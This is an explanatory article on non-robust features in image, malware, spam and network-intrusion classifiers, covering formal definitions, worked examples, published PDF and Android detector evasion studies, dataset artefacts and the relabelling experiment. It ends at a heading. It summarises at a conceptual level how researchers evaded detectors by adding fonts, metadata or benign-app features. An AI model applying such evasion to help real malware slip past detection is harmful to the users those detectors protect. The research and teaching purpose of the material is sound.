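# Non-robust features in image and security classifiers: why removing them does not make a classifier robust

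## What makes a feature non-robust?

A non-robust feature is a property of an input that helps a classifier predict the right class on ordinary data, but that an attacker can change without changing what the input is. The idea comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately mislead systems that learn from data. Much of the research concerns image recognition, but the same weakness matters in detectors of malware, spam and fraud, which real attackers try to mislead, often for money.

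A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog for a photograph, or benign or malicious for a file. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples. A feature here means any quantity computed from an input that the classifier can use to choose a class, such as the number of fonts in a PDF, whether an Android app requests a certain permission, or how furry the animal in a photograph looks. Engineers choose the features in advance for many malware detectors, while a neural network that classifies images learns its own during training.

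An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its true class. In security, the usual aim is evasion, which means getting a malicious input classified as benign while keeping its malicious function. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks and simpler models. The results on images were surprising because the changes could be too small for a person to notice.

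### What the attacker can do

A threat model is the statement of which changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. On knowledge, NIST separates white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system including its training data, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between. The permitted changes take more care to state. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treated the matter as a game between attacker and defender and described five degrees of freedom:

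- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given input and may alter it only in ways that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving change: the alteration may be obvious, as long as the content survives (a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person).
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may produce anything that would look like a real input to a person.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may produce anything that carries a required payload, such as malware that still works.
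- Unconstrained input: anything at all.

Image research mostly defines a small change by a strict numerical limit on how far an attacker may shift the colour values of a photograph's pixels. One standard limit, which *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adopts for its tests, is 4/255, meaning that no value may move by more than four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers then report standard accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy, the share that it still gets right under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both for four high-performing image classifiers trained to withstand this kind of change. On 1,000 photographs, the best of the four had a standard accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%, and the weakest had 71.0% and 42.2%.

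Real attackers often do not need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate a cropped picture or a re-filmed television screen. NIST reports a similar pattern with a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple cropping, masking and blurring.

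Malware allows even more freedom than images, since a file can change a great deal and remain just as harmful. But the file also has to keep working, which rules out many changes that would be trivial in an image. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes this using a problem space, which contains actual objects such as files, programs and scenes, and a feature space, which contains the lists of numbers computed from them. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list x = φ(z). For software, φ generally can't be reversed, because different programs can give the same list and some lists match no program. So an attacker who works out which numbers would fool the detector still has to find a file that produces them.

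Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on the attacker in the problem space. A transformation must be available to make the change, the program must keep its behaviour, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Changing a real program may also alter features that the attacker did not intend to change, which they call side-effect features. They argue that a cap on the total size of the change, the central rule in image research, matters less here.

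Security classifiers differ from image classifiers in two more ways. First, attackers can add features more easily than they can remove them. Many Android malware detectors record each feature as present or absent. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that making a feature present means adding the corresponding code, whereas making it absent may break something the malware needs. Second, attackers usually target only one class. A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, never the reverse. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) finds the same asymmetry in malware detection, network traffic filtering and financial fraud.

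### The definitions

Research on PDF malware used the phrase "non-robust features" earlier, but the formal definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their definitions are for a problem with two classes, where the input is x and the class y is either +1 or −1. A feature f is a function that turns x into a single number f(x), shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over all the data. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by a thousand could make it look more useful.

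A feature is useful, to degree ρ (rho, a number above zero), if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E is the average over inputs and their classes as they occur in the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points towards the true class and negative when it points away, so the average measures how well the feature tracks the class. When the two classes are equally common, this average is the correlation coefficient. A feature with a negative average is also useful once its sign is reversed.

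The second definition brings in the attacker. Write δ (delta) for a change to the input. The threat model fixes which changes are allowed, and the list may differ from one input to the next. A feature is robustly useful, to degree γ (gamma, also above zero), if

E[ lowest value of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ

The attacker picks the most damaging change for each input separately, and the average is then taken over the changed inputs. A useful feature is robust if it passes this test for some γ above zero, and non-robust if the allowed changes can destroy or reverse its correlation with the class. For software, x + δ stands for the features of the altered file, because δ can't literally be added to a program.

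Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definitions cover some features they did not intend. One example is the sum of a robust feature and a useless quantity that the attacker controls. Suppose the robust feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class 90% of the time, and the useless quantity is a coin flip worth +2 or −2. After rescaling, the sum has a usefulness of about 0.36, which the attacker can lower to about −0.54. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although only the robust part is predictive. They reply that their experiments, in which classifiers learned from relabelled images, could not have succeeded if all non-robust features were of this kind.

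The definitions also describe features, not attacks on a classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) restates the definitions for any number of classes and distinguishes adversarial examples that do not work through any useful features.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all files are malicious (y = +1) and half are benign (y = −1), and a detector has two features, each equal to +1 or −1. Feature A matches the class 90% of the time, and the attacker cannot change it. Feature B matches the class 98% of the time, but the attacker can freely set it to either value.

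| Feature | Agrees with the class | Usefulness | Worst case, any input alterable | Worst case, only malicious inputs alterable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 98% | 0.96 | −1 | −0.02 |

The product y · f(x) is +1 when the feature agrees with the class and −1 when it does not. Feature A therefore averages 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and its worst case is the same because nobody can change it. Feature B averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on untouched data, but an attacker who can alter every input can make B disagree with the class every time, which lowers the average to −1.

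If the attacker alters only malicious files, those files contribute −1 and the benign ones still contribute 0.96. Each group is half the data, so the average is (−1 + 0.96) / 2 = −0.02. In general, a feature of this sort with usefulness u has a worst case of (u − 1) / 2, which cannot rise above zero however useful the feature is. Although −0.02 is close to zero, a detector based on B would do badly, because it would miss every malicious file whose author changed B, even though it would still pass 98% of benign files.

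### Why ordinary training favours the fragile feature

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on the examples. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight w, and the loss is minus the average of y times that sum. For the two features above it comes to

−(0.80 · w_A + 0.96 · w_B)

A unit of weight on B lowers the loss by more than a unit of weight on A. The attacker's change δ does not appear in the loss, so training weights features only by their usefulness, regardless of whether an attacker can change them. The loss also does not include people's preference for identifying a cat by its tail or ears rather than by a faint pattern in the pixels.

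More sophisticated training would not help. If A and B make their mistakes independently, the statistically best way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, about 2.2 for A and 3.9 for B. B's weight is larger, so it decides every disagreement and the detector gives the same answers as B alone. Its standard accuracy is 98%. Its robust accuracy is zero if the attacker can alter any input. If the attacker can alter only malicious files, which are half the inputs, robust accuracy is 49%, because the detector still classifies nearly all the benign files correctly. Without B, the detector would score 90% on both measures.

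When the loss accounts for the attacker, the best choice is to leave B out. Ilyas and colleagues define this robust loss as the average over inputs of the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. If the attacker can alter any input, the loss becomes −(0.80 · w_A − |w_B|), so any weight on B, positive or negative, increases it. Leaving B out is enough in this toy problem because A is nearly as good a feature and the attacker can't change it.

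Real images contain many features of varying strength, and it is less obvious which of them training will pick up. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) analysed a simplified image made of patches. A few patches carry a strong, robust feature, like a cat's ears, and many more carry a faint, non-robust one that looks like noise. They proved that ordinary training of a small neural network on such images mainly learns the faint features, even though a network that relied on the strong ones would also classify the data well. The proof assumes that the faint patches are numerous enough to outweigh the strong ones in total. Whether this holds for photographs has to be tested, and their experiments on three standard small-image datasets agreed with the theory.

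### Three properties that are not the same thing

Non-robust features are often also superficial, imperceptible or unstable over time. These four properties are easy to confuse, but none of them implies another.

A superficial feature predicts the class because of how the examples were produced or collected, and has no part in what defines the class. For example, cows tend to stand on grass, so a grassy background helps predict that a photograph shows a cow, but grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Such a feature can be quite robust, since an attacker limited to tiny changes cannot replace the background. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty image classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to be as hard to classify as the threat model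 allows. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did. This increase was larger when the training had limited the overall size of the change than when it had limited the change to each pixel value separately. A feature can also be non-robust without being superficial. The word "pills" in an email selling pills reflects the purpose of the email, but the sender can misspell it.

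Imperceptibility depends on what people can notice. In images, it overlaps heavily with non-robustness, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes non-robust features as generally unrecognisable to humans and noise-like when isolated. In files, the overlap mostly disappears, because anyone with the right software can read a font count or a list of permissions, yet an attacker can still change some of them.

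Robust features are also not necessarily the ones that people use. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed about which of two classes was shown, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. Each of the four classifiers used matched individual choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. Because two classifiers disagreed on every image, the four were bound to average about 50%, so this result shows only that none of them did noticeably better than the rest. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

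Features can be unstable over time even when nobody is attacking the classifier at test time. *McNdroid* (2026) reports that Android malware detectors trained on samples from 2013 did substantially worse on samples from later years, as software and malware changed. The same feature can be both unstable over time and vulnerable to attack. *Trident* (2026) notes that a malware author may change static features, which are computed from a file without running it, by accident in a routine update, and that a skilled author can change them on purpose. But fixing one problem can worsen the other. McFadden and colleagues found that updating an attack-hardened detector with newer samples restored its accuracy but weakened its resistance to attack.

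### Robust against whom?

Feature A in the worked example is robust because, by assumption, the attacker cannot change it. If the attacker could change A, the same feature in the same data would not be robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore always depends on the threat model.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use a small statistical model in which many weak features together can predict the class better than one strong feature. Each input has one strong number, either +1 or −1, that usually equals the class, and many weak numbers that are each shifted very slightly towards the class on average. Suppose the strong number is right 90% of the time and there are 10,000 weak numbers, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak number is right only 50.8% of the time, but their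 sum is right 97.7% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every number by up to 0.04 hardly moves the strong number but makes all the weak ones lean the other way, which cuts the accuracy of their sum to 2.3%. A second attacker can change the numbers by a total of 2, divided among them in any way. That is enough to flip the strong number, but it barely affects the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 200 away from zero. The strong number is therefore robust only against the first attacker, and the sum only against the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier in this model can do better than coin-flipping when its error is averaged over the two attackers. They warn that the model is much simpler than real data, though they also measured trade-offs between types of attack on real images.

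A defender has to guess what kind of attacker to expect, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* says this is difficult in practice even for images. Adversarial training designed for attacks on images does not carry over to malware, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested a simple detector that compares each file with its nearest known neighbours. The detector failed against every altered malware sample when it used a large standard feature set, but withstood 93.5% of them when it used features that the researchers had picked by hand. The larger set gave the detector more information but also contained more fragile features that an attacker could exploit. Picking the smaller set required a risk analysis and a good knowledge of what attackers can do, and the researchers thought that applying the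 approach to another field would require an expert in that field to repeat the work.

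## How can a feature predict the class without any real link to it?

Malicious files differ from benign ones in many ways unrelated to the harm they cause, and a classifier may rely on any of these differences that predict the class. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) showed possible consequences of this for two detectors of malicious PDF files.

### Two PDF malware detectors

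The first detector, PDFrate, is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which classifies a file as malicious or benign. Its score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as a detection. The open-source copy that Xu and colleagues tested uses 135 features, including the numbers of fonts, pages and objects (the building blocks of a PDF), the positions and lengths of objects, and metadata such as the author and creation date.

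Hidost, the other detector, records which of 6,087 structural paths a file contains. A path is the chain of named parts that leads to an object, for example from the root of the document to its pages. Hidost's developers designed it to resist evasion. When they tested it against the strongest attack of its kind they could think of, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

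Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who could submit files and read the scores but knew only roughly what the features were. They automatically generated variants of 500 malicious files that both detectors caught. They opened the variants in an isolated virtual machine to check whether each still tried to contact the same internet addresses as the original. For all 500 files, they found variants that kept this behaviour and evaded PDFrate, and others that kept it and evaded Hidost.

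Hidost had done badly even before the evasion began. Of the 1,384 files that behaved as expected in the test environment, PDFrate caught 1,378 and Hidost only 502. PDFrate's figure is inflated because its training data came from the same archive. Hidost may have missed so many files because the malware was unfamiliar, or because of the software the researchers had used to rewrite each file before testing it.

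In one example, a file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 after it gained pages from a benign document. To estimate how much each feature contributed to the drop, Xu and colleagues changed only that feature in the original file to its new value and measured how far the score fell. They also restored only that feature's old value in the altered file and measured how far the score rose. The feature's influence is the sum of these two changes.

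| Feature | Original file | Altered file | Influence on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 70 | 0.506 |
| Objects | 11 | 230 | 0.177 |
| Streams (blocks of encoded content) | 4 | 74 | 0.062 |
| File size in bytes | 36,028 | 503,739 | 0.004 |
| Pages | 1 | 68 | 0.000 |

The number of fonts had by far the most influence, and the number of pages had none. But changing only the font count in the original file lowered PDFrate's score by just 0.114, to about 0.88, which was not enough to evade it. The evasion depended on several features changing together.

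Fonts predicted the class because the malicious files contained no text. An exploit, the part of the file that attacks the PDF reader, doesn't need text, so malware authors had not added any. Almost every ordinary document has text and therefore fonts. Metadata also predicted the class, because common PDF software writes it automatically, while people who put malicious files together by hand tended to leave it out. Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 2,507 had gained metadata.

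PDF malware relies heavily on JavaScript to carry its exploits, but PDFrate measured JavaScript by counting a keyword that usually accompanies a script. The targeted PDF reader ran scripts without that keyword. The count therefore measured how malware authors usually labelled their code, and they could change the label while keeping the code. The count was lower than in the original file in 10,728 of the 16,985 variants that evaded PDFrate.

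Hidost's features were harder to disturb by accident. Variants made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two of the 500 files, while variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388. But when Xu and colleagues targeted Hidost directly, they succeeded about three times as fast as they had with PDFrate.

### From a few bad features to all of them

*Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a test on 50 files and suggested that eliminating non-robust features could lead to more robust classifiers. In 2016 Xu and colleagues still recommended removing the features that their variants had changed, but they no longer expected this to be enough. They wrote that the problem with both detectors was that "all of the features are likely non-robust". If so, removing the non-robust features would leave the detectors with no features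 to use.

This conclusion goes further than the experiment. The evasive variants changed 68 of PDFrate's 135 features and only 38 of Hidost's 6,087. The other features may or may not be robust, because the search stopped once it found a variant that evaded detection. Xu and colleagues based their conclusion on the type of feature. Counts, positions and paths describe how someone built a file, and a malicious file can be built much like a benign one. They called for detectors to use features that depend on what a file's contents mean, but they did not look for conserved features, which cannot be changed individually without breaking the malicious function.

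An earlier study also suggests that PDFrate's weakness was not limited to a few features. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov considered an attacker who could freely change a sixth of the features and increase another sixth. These changes lowered the scores of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding examples of an expected attack to the training data, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when the actual attack differed from the expected one.

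### An Android detector that recognises benign apps

Drebin, a well-known research detector for Android malware, checks an app for a long list of features, such as permissions, calls to system functions and network addresses, and adds up the weights of those it finds. In *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020) trained it on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 apps from the following two years. It caught 94% of the malicious apps, and 99% of the apps it flagged were malicious.

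Drebin often distinguished malware from benign apps by recognising the benign ones. Of the 200 most common features, 59 occurred mainly in benign apps, including logging for debugging, notifications, and account management that saves users from logging in again. Malware authors have little use for these because they prefer as little contact with the user as possible and don't need to improve an app that already does its harm. Some also want the user to log in again to steal the password.

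The function that avoids repeated log-ins appeared in 50% of the benign training apps and 2% of the malicious ones. When that feature alone was added to 4,404 malicious apps that Drebin had detected, Drebin classified 127 of them as benign. With the 24 most common benign features added, Drebin detected only half of the malware. Even combining each malicious app with a randomly chosen benign one reduced the detection rate from 94% to 67%.

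Cao and colleagues then gave less weight to features that were more common in benign apps, without deleting any. The new version caught 93% of unaltered malware and 88% of the random combinations. It also withstood more added features common in benign apps than the earlier version did, but its detection rate still fell below 50% at about 140 of them. Cao and colleagues chose the features for these tests by how common they were in benign apps, so the results do not show how the new version would perform against an attacker who knew its weights.

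### Artefacts and fragile regularities

The same detector had a different problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined a large public collection of Android apps. About 80% of the apps came from Google Play, the official store, but among those that at least ten antivirus programs had flagged, about 70% came from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples from such a collection without checking the sources can easily end up with benign apps from one store and malicious apps from another.

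To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets around the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. A detector that only recognised the store would classify every app in the mixed-source dataset correctly but couldn't separate the classes in the Google Play dataset. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware in the mixed-source dataset but only 84.6% in the other. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. One of Drebin's five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com. Malware that gets past an official store's checks may also be harder to detect, which could explain some of the drop in detection.

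The store's address is an artefact of the dataset. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines an artefact as a feature that correlates with the class in the training distribution D but not in D*, the distribution for the task that people actually want to solve. An artefact therefore stops predicting the class on fresh data collected differently, even if nobody is attacking the classifier.

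The lack of logging in malware is probably not an artefact. If Cao and colleagues are right about the incentives of malware authors, the pattern also holds for malware outside their dataset, and so in D*. It is a real regularity but a fragile one, because an author who wants to evade detection can add logging. Artefacts and fragile regularities are both superficial features, since neither has any part in what makes an app malicious.

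Xu and colleagues called the missing fonts in malicious PDFs an artefact of the training data. By this definition, however, they may well have been a fragile regularity, because malware authors elsewhere had no more need for text than those whose files ended up in the archive. Settling the question would require malicious PDFs from an independent source.

### Artefacts in network traffic

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in the traffic between computers. Real traffic is hard to publish because it contains private messages and passwords, so many public datasets come from simulations or test networks. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, examined a simulated dataset that was then the largest public benchmark. They built a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of each incoming connection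 request and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training traffic.

An attack detector using one byte of the sender's address found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, about as good as the best systems in the original 1999 evaluation. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server, it found none. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic, so almost any new address in the simulation was a sign of an attack. Attack packets also differed from background packets by one in a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, probably because the two kinds of traffic came from different machines.

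Newer datasets have similar flaws. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million traffic records from a network of internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single machine. The dataset's creators had also staged each type of attack in its own period in a laboratory, so timestamps help identify the attacks in this dataset but are of no use for detecting later ones. Roy and Minu trained a detector made of decision trees on features of traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and timings, and then added timestamps. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, averaged over the two classes) rose from 92.58% to 99.28%. For one attack, in which an intruder intercepts traffic between devices, the detection rate rose from 35.7% to 99.5%.

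Removing the device addresses, the most obvious artefact, made little difference to the F1 score, which went from 88.36% to 88.07%. The score rose to 92.58% only when Roy and Minu also removed port numbers and details of the applications and protocols, but this gain is uncertain because the scores had a standard deviation of six to eight points over three runs. The larger removal also reduced the detection rate for one covert attack from 27.8% to zero. In this attack, infected devices send occasional requests disguised as ordinary look-ups of website names. Roy and Minu believe the detector had been recognising the attacking machine's address, which would mean it had never learned to recognise the attack itself.

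Other traffic datasets also have artefacts. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) found that combinations of ports and protocols can reveal the class in a widely used benchmark of encrypted traffic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, recommends removing such features or making them coarser, for example by recording only whether an address is local or global. It also recommends then checking whether spurious correlations remain.

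In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 19 datasets of encrypted traffic. They suspect a feature if it is strongly associated with the class, has no causal or protocol-level connection to it, and behaves differently in different environments. One example is the TCP window size, the amount of data that a device is ready to receive. They compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow, unreliable one. The distribution of window sizes differed far more between the two networks (a divergence of 2.36) than the distributions of packet lengths and control flags did (0.05 to 0.53). Whether a feature should be removed can also depend on the task. The name of the server that a device contacts can be a valid clue to which app someone is using, but it is weak evidence of malware because malware authors can change it.

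### When one artefact gives way to another

A more balanced dataset does not always lead a classifier to better features. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) studied this in Windows malware detection by varying how many benign files were packed. Packing compresses or encrypts a program without changing what it does, and both malware writers and ordinary developers often use it. Each of the study's six datasets had 8,792 files, half of them malicious. All the malicious files were packed, while the share of benign files that were packed rose from 0% to 100% across the six datasets.

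When no benign file was packed, the most important feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV". It comes from a routine sequence of instructions that a common compiler produces, and packing usually hides it. Once some benign files were packed, fragments of digital certificates became the most important features, and they remained so even when every file was packed. Overall, 85–90% of the features the analysis ranked as important had no connection with malicious behaviour. A second type of classifier gave similar results.

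These rankings come from a simplified decision tree that imitates the classifier, and people then judged which features were relevant. The certificate fragments may also be a real regularity rather than just an artefact, since legitimate companies commonly sign their software. That regularity would be fragile, because a file can contain a few bytes typical of a certificate without having a valid signature.

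Neural networks that read the raw bytes of a program seem to make more use of its code. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each part of a file contributed to the decisions of two such networks. About half of the total came from the section that holds the code. In benign files, however, 26% and 41% of the total for the two networks came from unused space that the compiler had left between sections, compared with 9% and 11% in malicious files. The sample had only 420 files, and all the benign ones came from a single installation of Windows 11, so the networks might use empty space differently on benign programs from other sources.

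### Shortcuts in images

Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes no longer kept to those positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

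Real shortcuts vary in how closely they are tied to the class. One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays performed well at the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then rely on how common pneumonia was there. That link came from the way the scans were combined into one dataset. The link between cows and grass also exists outside the dataset, because cows often stand on grass. Texture is tied even more closely to the class, since wrinkled grey skin is part of what an elephant looks like. But networks can rely on texture so heavily that they label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many of the faint patterns that attackers exploit in photographs are also genuine regularities.

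Collecting more of the same data may not help. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that systematic biases persist even in very large and varied datasets.

### How an experimenter can tell them apart

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random share of the examples, held out from training. This test cannot expose an artefact because the training and test examples share it. Roy and Minu compared a random split of their traffic records with one that kept all records from a recording session together, in either the training or the test data. For one set of features, the measured detection rate was 93.7% with the random split and 79.7% with the split by session.

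Holding out a whole source of data is a better test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models, leaving out one training dataset at a time. A feature that keeps roughly the same weight whichever dataset is left out probably reflects real attacks, but if its weight shrinks sharply or changes sign, its usefulness depended on particular datasets.

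But held-out data only help if they break the suspected link. In Roy and Minu's experiment, no recording session appeared in both the training and the test data. Timestamps still gave the detector a score of 99.28%, because different sessions of the same attack came from the same period. Cao and colleagues tested Drebin on apps from later years, which guards against patterns that soon go out of date. However, their benign apps came from Google Play and their malicious ones from a separate malware collection, so a difference between the sources could still have predicted the class.

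An experimenter can test a suspected cause by varying it while keeping the classes the same. Arp and colleagues did this with the app store, Mohammed and Zhang with packing, and Geirhos and colleagues with the position of the stars and moons. If performance drops, the classifier was relying on the suspected cause or on something that varies with it.

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, found that small, shallow networks can detect shortcuts, reasoning that such networks can learn only surface relationships. Mahoney and Chan similarly exposed a faulty dataset with a one-byte detector. But a simple classifier can still miss an artefact. The linear classifier in Roy and Minu's study scored 90.62% with or without timestamps, because the attacks fell in scattered periods that it could not separate with a single straight boundary.

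Tools that rank the features a classifier uses also help, but they cannot show whether a feature is an artefact. Judging that requires knowing how the data was produced and what the classifier is for. Arp and colleagues advise researchers to define the objective in advance, because a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another. They judged that 20% of the 30 security papers they reviewed had spurious correlations, but they could not always tell whether a paper had them if it did not try to explain its classifier's decisions.

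None of these tests involves an attacker, so a fragile regularity can pass them all. To find one, the experimenter has to change the feature while keeping the true class the same, as Xu and colleagues did with fonts and Cao and colleagues did with the log-in function. A feature that predicts the class in independently collected data but can be changed this way is a real regularity that an attacker can exploit. Better data collection can remove an artefact, but a classifier retrained on a perfectly representative sample would learn the fragile regularity again, because it helps predict the class until attackers respond.

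## Do adversarial changes to images carry features that generalise?

When an attacker adds fonts to a malicious PDF, it is clear which regularity the attacker is exploiting. An adversarial change to a photograph usually looks like faint noise, so it is far less obvious that it exploits any regularity. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possibilities, called World 1 and World 2. In World 1, a network is brittle because of bugs unrelated to the classes, such as overfitting to its training images, and fixing those bugs would also fix the brittleness. In World 2, the change alters features that help to classify new photographs, so even a network without bugs could learn them.

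Ilyas and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish the two possibilities. If a change to a photograph of a dog contains a useful feature of frogs, a new network should be able to learn something about frogs from it. If the change only exploits a quirk of one network, a new network should learn nothing useful from it.

### The relabelling experiment

The experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
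2. Pick a target class for each training photograph.
3. Find a small change that makes the network classify the photograph as the target class.
4. Give the altered photograph the target class as its label. A dog that the network now classifies as a frog gets the label "frog", although a person still sees a dog.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these relabelled photographs only.
6. Test the new network on untouched photographs with their correct labels.

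In symbols, step 3 looks for

x_adv = the x′ with the lowest L(x′, t), among all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph, t is the target class, and L is the first network's loss, which is low when the network gives t a high probability for x′. ‖x′ − x‖ is the straight-line distance between the pixel values of x′ and x, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that distance. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit was 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly would move each value by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

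The second dataset was restricted ImageNet, which groups some categories from a much larger collection into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule that sends every photograph of one class to the same other class. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on untouched test photographs.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
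|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks had learned a lot from labels that look almost entirely wrong. The restricted ImageNet scores are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 categories that make up its nine classes are dogs. If the test photographs have the same mix, a network that always output "dog" would score about 58%. But neither set of altered photographs encourages that output, because random targets make the nine labels about equally common and the fixed rule gives dogs the label of another class.

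The features could still have been artefacts of the dataset. This can be checked on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that resembles CIFAR-10 but differs somewhat. The random-target network scored 55% on it and the fixed-target network 44%, so most of what they had learned also held for newly collected photographs.

### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, dogs receive all ten labels equally often. A dog's visible shape therefore doesn't help predict the label, and the new network can ignore it without losing accuracy on these labels.

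In the version with fixed targets, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled each class as the next one in the list, so every dog in CIFAR-10 became a "frog". Crawford and colleagues point out that the new network could learn to predict this label from either the dog's shape or the faint pattern that the first network had classified as a frog. A network that learned the shapes would classify the dogs in the test set as frogs, make similar mistakes with the other classes, and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it relied heavily on the faint patterns even though the shapes also predicted its training labels.

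Ilyas and colleagues also scored the same network against the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. Its answers matched these labels on only 16.2% of the test photographs. On the remaining 40% or so, its answers matched neither the true class nor the shifted one.

They then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Such a network makes little use of non-robust features, so the search in step 3 inserts few of them. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The fixed-target network's predictions now matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of the test photographs, which means it had mostly learned the shapes. The original version thus depended on using an ordinary network to make the changes.

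### Robust features that leak into the changes

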